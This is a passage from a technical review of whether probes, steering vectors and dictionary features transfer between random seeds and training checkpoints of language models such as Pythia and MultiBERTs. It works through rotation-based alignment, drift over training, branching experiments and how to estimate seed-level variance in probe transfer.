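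The toy model's example of inversion has a similar weakness. A vector meant to strengthen the signal for closing brackets had no effect within its own seed at the lowest strength and cut accuracy by 0.183 in the other seeds, so there was no original effect to reverse.

Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control. If they disturb the other seeds as much as the steering vectors do, the steering vectors carry no usable meaning across seeds in raw coordinates. The steering vectors may also be noisy, since each came from only 20 sentences per class. In the invented model used earlier for the noise floor, two estimates from 20 examples per class would have an expected cosine of 0.09.

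McCann did not test whether a rotated vector works, which matters most for the question of alignment. The preprint's abstract says the rotation transfers steering vectors as well as dictionaries, but *Features of SAEs are universal* lists better steering after rotation among the predictions that could prove the account wrong if they fail.

### Probes carried between Pythia sizes

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing probes. They fitted affine maps between layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 4 of Pythia 160M on 180,000 web documents and checked them on another 1,000. The two models differ in size as well as starting weights, so aligning them should be harder than aligning two seeds of the same size.

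They trained a probe on the 70M model's activations, then applied it without retraining to the 160M model's activations, mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. Probes that read only 1 to 50 dictionary features also did better than probes on random features on most datasets. These small probes transferred badly on datasets about programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy. This means the mapping had preserved the information, but the probes' original weights were wrong for the mapped features.

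Transfer was much less complete by other measures. The 70M model's dictionary explained 83% of the variance on its own model and 48% after transfer to the 160M model. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a map from 512 dimensions can reach at most 512 of the larger model's 768. Running text through the first half of one model and the second half of the other raised the next-token loss from 3.14 to 3.99 in one direction and from 3.60 to 4.21 in the other. An ordinary probe can thus transfer almost perfectly through a map that loses much other information, since the concepts people usually probe for are probably among the easiest to transfer.

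Directions carried over from another model do worse in some other pairings. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that steering vectors computed in a model were stronger in most settings than vectors translated from another model. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used one model's probes to score how strongly each attention head of another model tracks truthfulness. It applied Procrustes to the probe weights of Vicuna and Mistral, two unrelated 7-billion-parameter models, which raised the correlation with the second model's own scores from 0.10 to 0.31. The gain is modest, and the fit used the same heads as the test. The paper also paired heads by position, although the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained models.

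### The missing test for seeds

No published study of MultiBERTs or PolyPythias seems to have used a fitted map to carry a probe from one seed to another and compared it with a retrained probe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared their seeds' probes only in raw coordinates, so their angles above 80° don't show how closely a rotation would align the probes.

One result from MultiBERTs hints that aligning coordinates would help. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) compares two seeds through their shared vocabulary, which needs no fitted rotation. It multiplies each of a model's weight vectors by all the token embeddings, giving one score per token. Rotating the whole model rotates its weight vectors and embeddings together, so the scores stay the same. Using these scores, each layer's feed-forward weights in one seed matched those of the corresponding layer in the other,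 and other seed pairs gave the same result. Without projecting the weights onto the vocabulary in this way, the matching looked random.

The same method would work for concept directions. A researcher could score every token along each seed's sentiment direction and correlate the two lists of scores. If "wonderful" scores high and "dreadful" scores low along both directions, the directions have something in common, whatever their raw cosine. The scores might also agree simply because both models give common words unusual embeddings, so directions from shuffled labels would have to be the baseline.

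The ten existing PolyPythias runs at 160M are enough to test this for probes. The test would fit a rotation and an affine map between each pair of seeds on opinion-rich text, then use each map to transfer a probe and a difference-of-means direction. It would score both, with refitted thresholds, on reviews not used in either fit. Repeating the fit with the text pairs shuffled would show how much accuracy a map can produce without matching text. If the transferred probe were nearly as accurate as a retrained one and the shuffled version stayed near 50%, the low raw similarity between seeds would mostly reflect different coordinates.

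## Is an earlier checkpoint of the same run closer than another seed?

An earlier checkpoint is closer in raw coordinates, at least in the only run where the two have been compared. At step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, a Pythia 70M model is already much closer to its own final coordinates than a finished model from another seed is. After alignment, two finished models from different seeds seem to match better than a finished model and its own early checkpoint, but the evidence for this is weaker.

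### One scale for both comparisons

McCann fitted a rotation R between seed 1's layer-3 activations at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and measured its distance from the identity matrix, ‖R − I‖, as he had between seeds. The distance was 16.81 between the two checkpoints, compared with an average of 31.99 between seeds.

These distances are easier to interpret as cosines. Since the squared distance is 2d − 2·tr(R),

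tr(R)/d = 1 − ‖R − I‖² / (2d)

The left-hand side is the average cosine between a direction and the direction R turns it into. For each coordinate axis, that cosine is the corresponding diagonal entry of R, and the trace adds up all d of them. Any other set of perpendicular axes gives the same trace, so the average does not depend on the choice of axes.

With d = 512, the within-run distance gives a cosine of 1 − 282.6/1,024 = 0.72, or an angle of about 44°. The distance between seeds gives a cosine of 0.0006. A typical direction therefore keeps most of its orientation over the last 98% of training, but is nearly orthogonal to its counterpart from another seed.

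We can't tell from an average of 0.72 how far any particular concept's direction turned. Every direction might have turned by 44°, or about 370 might have stayed the same while the other 140 turned by 90°. In the second case, a sentiment direction could have turned by 90° or not at all.

The probes that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on MultiBERTs show the same raw order. The angles were 5° to 45° between neighbouring checkpoints for most of training, about 60° between models that share starting weights but not exact data, and over 80° between seeds. The persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B also fit this order. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, while vectors from a second seed should have a cosine of about 0.01 with them.

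Van der Wal and colleagues measured probe subspaces in PolyPythias turning 20° every thousand steps late in training. If each turn were in a new random direction, 140 of them would leave a cosine of about 0.0002. McCann's average cosine of 0.72 over the same 140,000 steps allows such turns to be only about 4° each. Much of the 20° is therefore probably noise from retraining the probes, movement back and forth, or change in directions where activations barely vary. The comparison is loose, because McCann measured the whole activation space at one layer and the probes read a mixture of layers.

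### Half the distance is not half the rotations

The distance within a run is roughly half the distance between seeds, but that doesn't mean a run covers half the volume of rotations that different seeds cover. Even in three dimensions, a ball with half the radius has only an eighth of the volume, and the rotations of a 512-dimensional space form a space with 130,816 dimensions. The distance therefore doesn't support McCann's description of it as about 50% of the "volume" that different seeds cover. Nor does it support the claim in *Features of SAEs are universal*, his post on the same work, that one training run is equivalent to about half the orthogonal group, the set of all rotations and reflections.

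Almost all rotations also lie at nearly the same distance from the identity. *Linear functions on the classical matrix groups* proves that the trace of a random orthogonal matrix nearly follows a standard normal distribution, and in 512 dimensions the error in any probability is at most 0.7%. Almost every random rotation is therefore between 31.9 and 32.1 from the identity. A ball centered on the identity that contains half of all rotations has a radius of 32.00.

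The rotation McCann fitted within the run has a trace of about 371, so at least one of its 512 diagonal entries must be 0.72 or more. In a random rotation, each diagonal entry is the cosine between an axis and a random direction, and the probability that it reaches 0.72 is about 10⁻⁸⁴. Across all 512 entries, this means that fewer than one random rotation in 10⁸⁰ comes this close to the identity. *Orthonormal Systems in Linear Spans* (2012) states the general rule that, for any set holding more than half of all rotations, the share lying farther than ε from the set shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cε²d), for some constant c.

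After a run has drifted 44°, about half of 90°, its coordinates are still strongly related to its early ones, which the phrase "half the orthogonal group" obscures.

### After alignment

McCann also repeated his dictionary test between checkpoints of Pythia and of his toy bracket-matching model, where d is 64. The cosines below come from applying the conversion to his distances.

| Comparison | Average cosine | Explained variance, raw | Explained variance, rotated |
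|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, one run, steps 3,000 and 143,000, layer 3 | 0.72 | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M, different seeds at step 143,000, seven places | 0.0006 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Toy model, one run, steps 30,000 and 58,000, seven places | 0.16 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
| Toy model, independent seeds | 0.01 to 0.09 | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |

The Pythia dictionary explained 0.907 of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained on, 0.18 more than the 0.73 it explained after rotation. Different seeds did better. A rotation can correct for differences in where models store information, but it cannot make the activations of a model trained on 2% of its text behave like those of a model trained on all of it. This suggests that the seed determines where a model stores information, while training time determines what information it stores.

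The comparison is incomplete because McCann shows the layer-3 score between seeds, and the dictionary's ceiling in that experiment, only as bars in a chart. He reports that places in the middle of the network did best, and layer 3 is in the middle of the six layers, so its score is probably well above 0.85. But a dictionary that reaches only 0.907 on its own model is unlikely to reach 0.99 on another seed, so either layer 3 was not among the best places or the two experiments used different dictionaries.

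The shortfall is smaller between seeds than within the run, whatever the missing numbers are. Explained variance cannot exceed 1, so the shortfall between seeds is at most about 0.15 at any of the seven places, compared with 0.18 within the run. This small margin assumes the worst case, in which layer 3 scored as badly as the place before the first layer and had a ceiling of 1.

The toy model shows no reversal, since after rotation its two checkpoints matched each other at least as well as independent seeds did. Both checkpoints come from the second half of a run of at most 60,000 steps, when the model had probably already learned its task. The division between coordinates and content would predict this result, because two late checkpoints of one run share both. The reversal on Pythia depends on step 3,000 being so early. In van der Wal and colleagues' curves, probe subspaces were still moving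 at nearly their fastest rate at that step.

### What 0.73 measures

An early checkpoint can score lower after rotation even if it has the same concepts, because rotations preserve length and so can't correct for a change in the size of the activations. Dictionary features fire only above a threshold. If the activations at step 3,000 were half as long as at the end, many features would fire weakly or not at all, and the reconstruction would be worse even if no direction had changed. Two seeds at the same step presumably have activations of about the same size, so comparing them avoids this problem.

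A rotation also can't change how unevenly activations vary across directions. If the early model's variation is spread over more or fewer directions than the final model's, even the best rotation will leave some mismatch. In the toy model, even noise with the right mean and covariance scored well, so a difference in covariance alone could explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.85.

The test also runs in only one direction. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes 0.907 as the final checkpoint's score on itself, which implies that McCann trained the dictionary on the final model and applied it to the early one. A concept the model hadn't yet learned at step 3,000 wouldn't lower the score, because its feature would stay inactive. The score falls when the early activations vary in ways the final dictionary doesn't cover. Training a dictionary at step 3,000 and applying it to the final model would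 show more directly what the later training added.

The part of the activations that a rotation fails to match may also matter little for concepts. Zhou and colleagues used rotations to match activations between models trained on different languages. At layer 8 the remaining error was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target activations, yet the same rotations could match sentences to their translations. About 93% of the error lay outside the 10 directions along which the target activations varied most, and 68% to 74% lay outside the top 50. An early Pythia checkpoint could likewise have a large reconstruction error and still have a sentiment direction that carries over well.

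Firing correlations would test content better, but McCann reports them only between seeds. The claim that training time determines content is therefore based on a measure that only partly reflects content.

The dictionary failed completely, with a raw score of −0.86, although the average cosine was 0.72. As between seeds, a shift in the average activation could explain this. Even if the dictionary reconstructed everything else perfectly, a shift 1.4 times the typical distance between an activation and the average would produce a score of −0.86. Maruyama and Pace saw the average activation for harmless requests move during OLMo's training, so a shift in Pythia would not be surprising. Such a shift would leave a difference of means unchanged.

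### When the distance overstates the change

In the toy model, ‖R − I‖ between the two checkpoints fell from 10.4 at the input to between 2.9 and 3.0 in the late layers. The corresponding average cosines are 0.16 at the input, almost as low as between independent seeds, and 0.93 in the late layers. McCann concludes that drift is concentrated at the input and that the output weights keep the later layers from drifting. But the uncorrected dictionary scored at least 0.90 at every layer, including the input, which would be impossible if the input directions had turned by 81° on average.

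The likely cause is that the input uses few of its dimensions. The toy model has nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so its centred input activations vary in at most 14 of the 64 dimensions. If nothing changed in those 14 dimensions between the two checkpoints, the fit would leave them alone but could turn the other 50 in any way. The trace would be about 14 and the distance about 10.0, so even an unchanged model would give a distance close to the measured 10.4.

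A weighted average would largely remove the problem. Let C be the covariance matrix of all the activations at one checkpoint. Then

tr(RC) / tr(C)

counts each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. Take a model with two numbers per activation, where the second number never changes. A fit between two identical checkpoints may leave the second axis alone or flip it. The unweighted average cosine is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the weighted average is 1 in both.

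Pythia's layer-3 activations surely vary in many more than 14 directions, but the same effect may have contributed to the distance of 16.81. If the fit was nearly arbitrary in the low-variance directions, then the high-variance directions, and difference-of-means directions with them, could have moved less than the average cosine of 0.72 suggests. Probes that rely on low-variance directions could still have moved a lot. Between seeds, the average cosine is already close to zero, so arbitrary parts of the fit can hardly lower it. Correcting for this effect would probably widen the raw gap between drift and the difference between seeds.

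McCann's cross-checkpoint result on Pythia covers one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed, and in his post he calls it the most dubious part of the work. He expects a fuller set of measurements to show the rotation getting smaller towards the output. An unweighted distance could produce that pattern even if the drift were the same at every layer, because Pythia's activations before the first layer also vary in very few directions.

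The public PolyPythias checkpoints are enough for a proper comparison. One could take a final 70M model as the reference and align its own earlier checkpoints and the final models of the other seeds to it. An earlier checkpoint's score has to approach the ceiling as its step approaches 143,000, while the score of another seed's final model is fixed. If that model scores higher than the step-3,000 checkpoint but below the ceiling, the earlier checkpoints must overtake it at some step in between. That step could differ between a sentiment direction and the whole activation space, so the test should cover both.

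## Are late-training directions more reproducible than early ones?

Late-training directions change less between checkpoints than early ones, but they are no more similar across seeds in raw coordinates. It is unknown whether they are more similar once the seeds' representations are aligned, because nobody seems to have transferred a concept direction between aligned seeds at several points in training.

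A sentiment direction could stop changing within each training run and still differ between runs. The angle between neighbouring PolyPythias checkpoints shrinks late in training, probably in part because the learning rate falls, but the angles Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured between MultiBERTs seeds stay above 80° throughout.

Early and late directions are most likely to differ in reproducibility after alignment, because alignment removes the arbitrary coordinates and leaves what the models have learned. The evidence is indirect and comes from the models' answers, their probe scores and the timing of their attention heads.

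### Agreement with the final model and with other seeds

A rotated copy of a model gives the same answers as the original. We can therefore compare two models' answers without an alignment map, and this can show whether they have learned similar things.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the PolyPythias models' answers on multiple-choice tests, including two sets of science questions, ARC (Easy) and SciQ. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the matches that two models would produce by chance:

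κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if the models answered independently, each choosing options at its usual frequencies. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance agreement gives κ = 0. With four options chosen equally often, p_e is 0.25, so a κ of 0.7 means the models match on about 78% of questions, and a κ of 0.5 means they match on about 63%.

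The researchers compared each checkpoint with the last checkpoint of the same run, and also with seed 0 at the same step.

| Training step | κ with the same run's final answers | κ with seed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | about 0.5 | about 0.7 |
| about 10,000 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 143,000 | 1, by definition | about 0.5 |

At step 1,000, a model agrees more with other seeds at the same step than with its own finished version. From about step 10,000 until the end of training, its agreement with its own final answers rises, but its agreement with seed 0 stays at about 0.5, so more training does not bring its answers closer to another run's.

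Some of the rise in agreement within a run is unavoidable, because the last checkpoint is compared with itself. The settled answers are not necessarily more accurate. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every model size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models.

The peak could lie anywhere between steps 512 and 3,000, because the researchers evaluated steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 but none in between. The mix-up over seed 0's training data may also have lowered the agreement at 14M and 31M.

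### Could early agreement be shallow?

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early peak is an artefact of all the models first choosing the same wrong answer. The numbers are consistent with this. If two models match on 78% of questions but each gets only 35% right, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 43%.

A high κ requires both models' choices to vary from question to question in the same way, so their shared default cannot be as simple as always choosing the first option. If both models did that, they would agree on every question, but p_e would also be 1 and κ would be undefined.

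Word frequency could produce this pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues cite findings that language models rely mainly on how common each token is before they learn to use context. ARC scores each option by the probability the model gives its text, so a model that has learned only word frequencies will tend to favor short options made of common words, whatever the question. Models trained from different seeds learn nearly the same frequencies from the Pile, so they would tend to pick the same option.

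Early concept directions could agree across seeds for a similar reason. The harmfulness directions in a nearly untrained OLMo separated requests by their words, and two early models' sentiment directions might likewise do little more than separate "wonderful" from "dreadful". Those directions could match closely once the two models' activation spaces are aligned, even though neither model yet represents the sentiment of a whole sentence.

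An alignment map could even create some of this agreement. In an untrained model, an activation consists mostly of the token's random embedding. A few hundred very common tokens make up around half of ordinary text, and an affine map in 512 dimensions can match that many unrelated points exactly. It could therefore map one untrained model's common tokens onto another's. Testing on held-out documents would not reveal this, because the same common tokens appear there too.

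One useful control is to align the seeds at step 0 as well, which shows how much similarity the map produces before any learning. Another is to test the directions on reviews worded differently from those used to find them. The early agreement would be shallow if the similarity between aligned seeds peaked near step 1,000 and then fell, as κ does, and most of the peak disappeared when the wording changed.

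### Equal probe scores, different directions

Probe scores follow nearly the same course in every seed. In PolyPythias, macro-F1 starts to improve around step 1,000 and rises quickly until about step 10,000. It then stays level for most tasks, except in the smaller models.

Codelength follows the same schedule, as it starts to improve around step 1,000 and levels off around step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues report it as a ratio to the codelength of a probe on the untrained model, so a lower ratio means that training has made the information easier to read. Models above 100 million parameters end with a ratio 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models on tasks about meaning, such as named entities and sentiment. On syntactic tasks, such as parts of speech, larger and smaller models end with similar ratios.

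The five MultiBERTs runs also have similar F1 scores, but F1 levels off at different times for different tasks. Parts of speech and topic pass 90% of their final F1 within 10,000 steps. Syntactic dependencies and coreference take until about step 100,000. F1 on named entities is still improving after that, and sentiment gets a second small boost.

Van der Wal and colleagues remark that the learning phases come at the same time in the two suites, which is true in steps but not in amount of text. By step 10,000, a PolyPythias run has processed about 21 billion tokens. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimate about 133 million for their early BERT runs at the same step, because most of the sentence pairs are far shorter than the 512-token limit. At that rate, the first trained MultiBERTs checkpoint, at step 20,000, has processed about as much text as a Pythia run at step 130. If the sequences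 were full-length, the equivalent would be step 1,250.

Two seeds can have equal F1 scores but dissimilar directions, because the researchers retrain the probe on each model, and each probe learns a direction that encodes the information in that model.

Runs with equal codelengths can also have different probe directions, because the penalty on the probe's weights favours information that sits on few coordinates, regardless of which ones. The five MultiBERTs runs therefore have similar scores even though their probes are nearly perpendicular.

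Better decodability can also make late directions look more reproducible than they are. In the invented model used earlier for the noise floor, two estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of 0.83 with 1,000 reviews per class. If the average positive and negative reviews are only half as far apart at an early checkpoint, with the same spread within each class, the expected cosine there is 0.56. Two perfectly aligned seeds that shared the same direction at both checkpoints would then appear to grow more alike, from 0.56 to 0.83, only because the later estimates are less noisy. A study of aligned seeds over training therefore needs a split-half correction at every checkpoint.

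### Attention heads develop on time but in different layers

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block, and each one selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how heads in Pythia models learn to use context to interpret ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb".

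They took 504 pairs of sentences containing the same ambiguous noun, with human ratings of how related its two uses are. For each pair, they computed the cosine distance between the model's activations for the noun. They measured how well the model separates the meanings by R², the share of variation in the ratings that this distance explains. They also recorded how strongly each attention head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning.

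The researchers repeated these measurements on nine seeds of Pythia 14M at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, R² changed sharply at similar steps, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart there, so they cannot show whether the seeds differ by a few hundred steps.

The head that attended most strongly to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

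Two seeds may compute the same feature at different layers, which matters when comparing directions at a fixed layer. For example, one seed's residual stream may already contain the information that "lamb" refers to food after layer 3, while another's does not contain it until after layer 4. No rotation can align a feature that one of the models has not yet computed, so a low similarity at layer 3 could reflect this difference in timing rather than different representations of the concept. Comparing every layer of one seed with every layer of the other would distinguish these two explanations.

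A PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the batches, although Rivière and Trott describe the seeds as trained on the same sequence of tokens. The starting weights may therefore not be the only reason that the heads end up in different layers. The split between layers may also not carry over to larger models, because the 14M model separates word meanings poorly. In the original run, its R² was 0.15 at the end of training, compared with 0.52 for the 410M model.

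The heads' roles changed even within the original 14M run. Rivière and Trott disabled two heads in layer 3 at each checkpoint. Disabling one hurt performance mostly early in training, and disabling the other hurt it mostly later. So a single run can keep the same ability while the parts that produce it change, and a concept direction that depends on those parts might change with them.

### Branching experiments

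A branching experiment is the cleanest way to find out when a direction becomes fixed. A researcher trains two copies of a checkpoint on the same remaining text in different orders, then compares their directions at the end. Repeating this from earlier and later checkpoints shows how much shared training the copies need to end up with the same direction.

The two copies start with the same coordinates, so their directions can be compared without an alignment map. They also follow the same learning-rate schedule, so the comparison separates settling from slower change.

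A branching experiment can also distinguish how far a direction moves from how unpredictably it moves. Suppose a sentiment direction turns by 40° between step 10,000 and the end of training. If training on the remaining text always turns it the same way, two copies branched at step 10,000 finish with the same direction, and the cosine between them is 1. If each copy turns 40° in a random direction, the expected cosine is about 0.59, an angle of 54°. A single run can't distinguish these cases because it shows a 40° turn in both.

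Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on image networks. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two copies' final weights, counting a rise in loss as a barrier between the models. Copies that split after an early part of training finished with essentially no barrier between them.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained language models that read text one byte at a time. The models came in six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, and each was branched at four points. They measured how much two models' predictions disagree by averaging the models' log-probabilities and recording how far the resulting loss fell below the models' average loss. This gap is zero for identical models. They then expressed each pair's disagreement as a percentage of the disagreement between two independent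 seeds.

| Share of training before the branch | Disagreement in predictions, as a share of that between independent seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% to 104% |
| 2.5% | 83% to 97% |
| 12.5% | 66% to 72% |
| 62.5% | 25% to 38% |

Predictions become fixed gradually during training. The reduction in disagreement between runs grows roughly with the square root of the fraction of training they share, and the fitted curve implies that branching halfway through removes about 63% of the disagreement. A falling learning rate before the branch cannot explain this pattern, because the learning rate was constant from the end of a brief warm-up until 80% of the way through training, and every branch point came before the final decay.

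By contrast, the copies' final weights were more similar when the copies branched later. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed the correlation between the two copies' final weights without reordering or rotating anything. It was between 0.37 and 0.58 for copies that branched after 0.5% of training, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for those that branched after 62.5%. Leaving out the embeddings, output weights and normalisation gains lowers the correlation for the early-branching copies to between 0.15 and 0.22.

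So two copies can disagree in their predictions about as much as independent seeds do while still sharing some of their coordinates. In a branching test of concept directions, the raw cosine might therefore stay well above chance even for very early branches. The 60° angle (cosine 0.5) between EarlyBERTs and MultiBERTs probes is consistent with this, since that comparison is in effect a branch at step 0.

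The experiment has only one original run and one continuation for each model size and branch point, and a single independent run as the reference. The ranges in the table therefore show variation across model sizes and give little information about variation across repeated runs.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used a much smaller disturbance. They trained pairs of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models that were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in one model's batch, then continued both models on the same data in the same order. They did this for eight seeds.

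By the end of training, that one row had moved the two models apart by up to 44.1% of the distance between models with different seeds. If the weight vectors from different seeds have equal length and are roughly perpendicular, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.81 between the two models. They had reached 92% of their final separation halfway through training.

The loss barrier within a pair was 3.0% of the barrier between seeds. A low barrier means that averaging the two models' weights gives a model that still works. Averaging would probably fail if the two models kept their features in unrelated coordinates, so this is indirect evidence that the models in a pair still shared most of their concept directions. But replacing one row is a much smaller change than reordering all the remaining text, so the result does not show that GPT-2's directions are fixed after 2% of training.

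Speck and Shepard also cite Kwok and colleagues (2025), who changed the weights themselves at a chosen training step and then trained the changed and unchanged copies side by side. Changes made early in training affected the outcome most.

The language-model experiments described here measured predictions and weights, but their design would also work for concept directions. The EarlyBERTs runs are convenient to start with because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues released the optimiser's internal state with the checkpoints, along with scripts that recreate the data order. Without the optimiser's state, Adam's running averages would restart from zero and disturb both copies at the branch. Training one of these models for 40,000 steps took about 50 hours, so two continuations from step 1,000 would take about 100 hours.

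After training, the researcher would compute the sentiment direction in each copy from a separate half of the labelled reviews, because copies with shared coordinates would also share sampling errors if they used the same reviews. Also, two copies that split at step 39,000 will agree at step 40,000 even if the direction was not yet fixed, since neither copy has had time to change much. Training every pair for the same number of steps after the split, at the same learning rate, would avoid this.

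## How much of the variation in probe transfer comes from the seed?

Nobody seems to have published the seed's share of the variation for probes transferred between seeds. In related measurements, that share ranges from about a third to nearly all of the variation, depending on the quantity measured. The ten PolyPythias runs at each model size are enough for a rough direct estimate, but the analysis has to account for each seed appearing in many of the comparisons.

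### A model of transfer accuracy

Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on each of the ten 160M runs and tests each probe on the other nine. Let y_ab be the accuracy, in percentage points, of seed a's probe on seed b's activations. There are 90 such scores, one for each ordered pair of seeds, and each is a sum of five parts:

y_ab = μ + s_a + t_b + p_ab + e_ab

- μ is the average over all possible pairs of seeds.
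- s_a is the source-seed effect, or how much better seed a's probes transfer than the average seed's.
- t_b is the target-seed effect, or how much more easily other seeds' probes read sentiment in seed b.
- p_ab is the pair effect, which belongs to this combination only. Two seeds might, for example, happen to compute sentiment at the same layer.
- e_ab is the estimation error, which would change if the researcher drew different reviews to train or test the probe.

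The last four parts each average zero, and their variances add up to the variance of a single score. The seed's share is the part of that total due to the source, target and pair effects, since all three would be zero if every run ended with the same model. Psychologists use the same equation, called the social relations model, to study how members of a group rate one another.

In an invented example, the variances are 4 for the source, 9 for the target, 3 for the pair and 4 for error, in squared percentage points. The total is 20, and the first three terms make up the seed's share, which is 16/20, or 80%.

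### Estimating each term

The simplest estimates come from subtracting one score from another, which cancels whatever the two share. Half the squared difference then equals, on average, the sum of the variances of the components they don't share.

| Scores compared | Comparisons among ten seeds | Variances left | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of seeds, new reviews | depends on the number of repeats | error | 4 |
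| Same target, different sources | 360 | source + pair + error | 11 |
| Same source, different targets | 360 | target + pair + error | 16 |
| No seed in common | 2,520 | all four | 20 |

The source variance is the last row minus the third, 20 − 16 = 4, and the target variance is the last row minus the second, 20 − 11 = 9. The first row is the error, 4, and the pair effect is the remainder, 20 − 4 − 9 − 4 = 3. An estimate found by subtraction can be negative when the true variance is small.

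Estimating the first row requires repeatedly training and testing probes, with new reviews each time. If the researcher trains only one probe per source, that probe's error is the same in all nine scores from that source, and the calculation counts it as a source effect. Similarly, if the researcher uses a single test set and its reviews are unusually hard, all 90 scores fall, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

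The error term can be large. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how language models represent syntax, trained probes on seven fixed models with three probe seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0 to 6.4 points, or up to 7.9 points with the usual correction for a sample of three. The corrected variance is therefore up to 62 squared points, compared with 4 in the invented case. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, so the test sets probably had 48 items, and each item would change the score by about 2 points. A test set of several thousand reviews would have much less error.

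Having only ten seeds also limits the precision of the other estimates. Even if the researcher could observe the ten target effects exactly, and they followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance would run from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. For an estimate of 9, that is 4.3 to 30. With the five MultiBERTs runs that have intermediate checkpoints, the interval widens to between 0.36 and 8.3 times the estimate.

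### Why 90 pairs are not 90 observations

Seed 1 is the source in nine of the 90 scores and the target in another nine. If sentiment is unusually hard to read in seed 1, all nine scores with seed 1 as the target will be low, and averaging them will not remove the effect.

Ignoring this, one would divide the total variance by 90 and take the square root, which gives a standard error of √(20/90) = 0.47 points for the mean. But the mean contains only ten different source effects and ten different target effects. If the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated, its variance is

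4/10 + 9/10 + 3/90 + 4/90 = 1.38

and the correct standard error is 1.17 points, 2.5 times the naive one. The 90 scores carry about as much information about the mean as 14 or 15 independent ones. A difference of 2 points between two methods could look decisive with the naive error and unremarkable with the correct one.

Source and target effects may well be correlated, since a model that represents sentiment cleanly could be both a good source and a good target. With a correlation of 0.5 the standard error would rise to 1.41 points, and with −0.5 it would fall to 0.88. The correlation can be estimated from the 720 comparisons in which one seed is the target of one score and the source of the other. Half the average squared difference between the two scores equals 20 minus the covariance of the two effects.

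Some studies use a single seed as the source. All 56 rotations that McCann fitted between Pythia seeds, for example, involve seed 1. If a researcher transferred probes from one source to eight targets in the invented case, the standard error would be √(4 + 9/8 + 7/8) = 2.4 points. Estimating it from the spread of the eight scores would give only 1.4, because they all contain the same source effect. Adding more targets or more places in the network would not reduce the source's contribution to the error, but using other seeds as sources would.

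### The Multi-Bootstrap

Formulas like these need a separate derivation for each design. Sellam and colleagues released a more general method with MultiBERTs, called the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the seeds and the test items together. It works as follows:

1. Put the models' predictions in a table with one row per test item and one column per pretraining seed.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. Draw the columns in the same way.
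3. Compute the metric for each drawn column on the drawn rows, then average over the columns.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their examples). The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

If each pretraining seed has several classifiers, the method averages their scores within the seed on every draw. Sellam and colleagues prove that the estimated spread approaches the true spread as the numbers of seeds and items both grow.

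When both versions of a model come from the same pretrained checkpoint, the comparison is paired, and each draw uses the same seeds and items for both versions and records the difference. When the two groups of models can't be matched, the comparison is unpaired, and each draw picks seeds separately for each group but still uses the same items. Paired comparisons are usually more sensitive because a seed's peculiarities affect both versions and largely cancel.

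Their case study measures gender bias in coreference, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. For each of the 25 seeds, they trained five small classifiers on the activations of the frozen BERT model and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and the real proportion of women in it. To reduce the bias, they trained each BERT model for 50,000 more steps on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped.

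The bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds before this treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. Because the ranges overlap, comparing one checkpoint from before with one from after could have shown a rise or a fall. In the paired analysis, the average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy hardly changed (p = 0.21).

The researchers then trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, which requires an unpaired comparison with the treated models. The new models' bias was lower (0.192 against 0.256), but not significantly (p = 0.132). Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053. Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, which would have suggested a clear effect by ignoring the limited number of occupations.

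### Resampling pairs of seeds

Each probe-transfer prediction has a test review, a source seed and a target seed. Each draw should pick ten seeds with replacement and use the same list for sources and targets. Drawing the two separately would treat seed 1 as two unrelated models and miss any correlation between its source and target effects.

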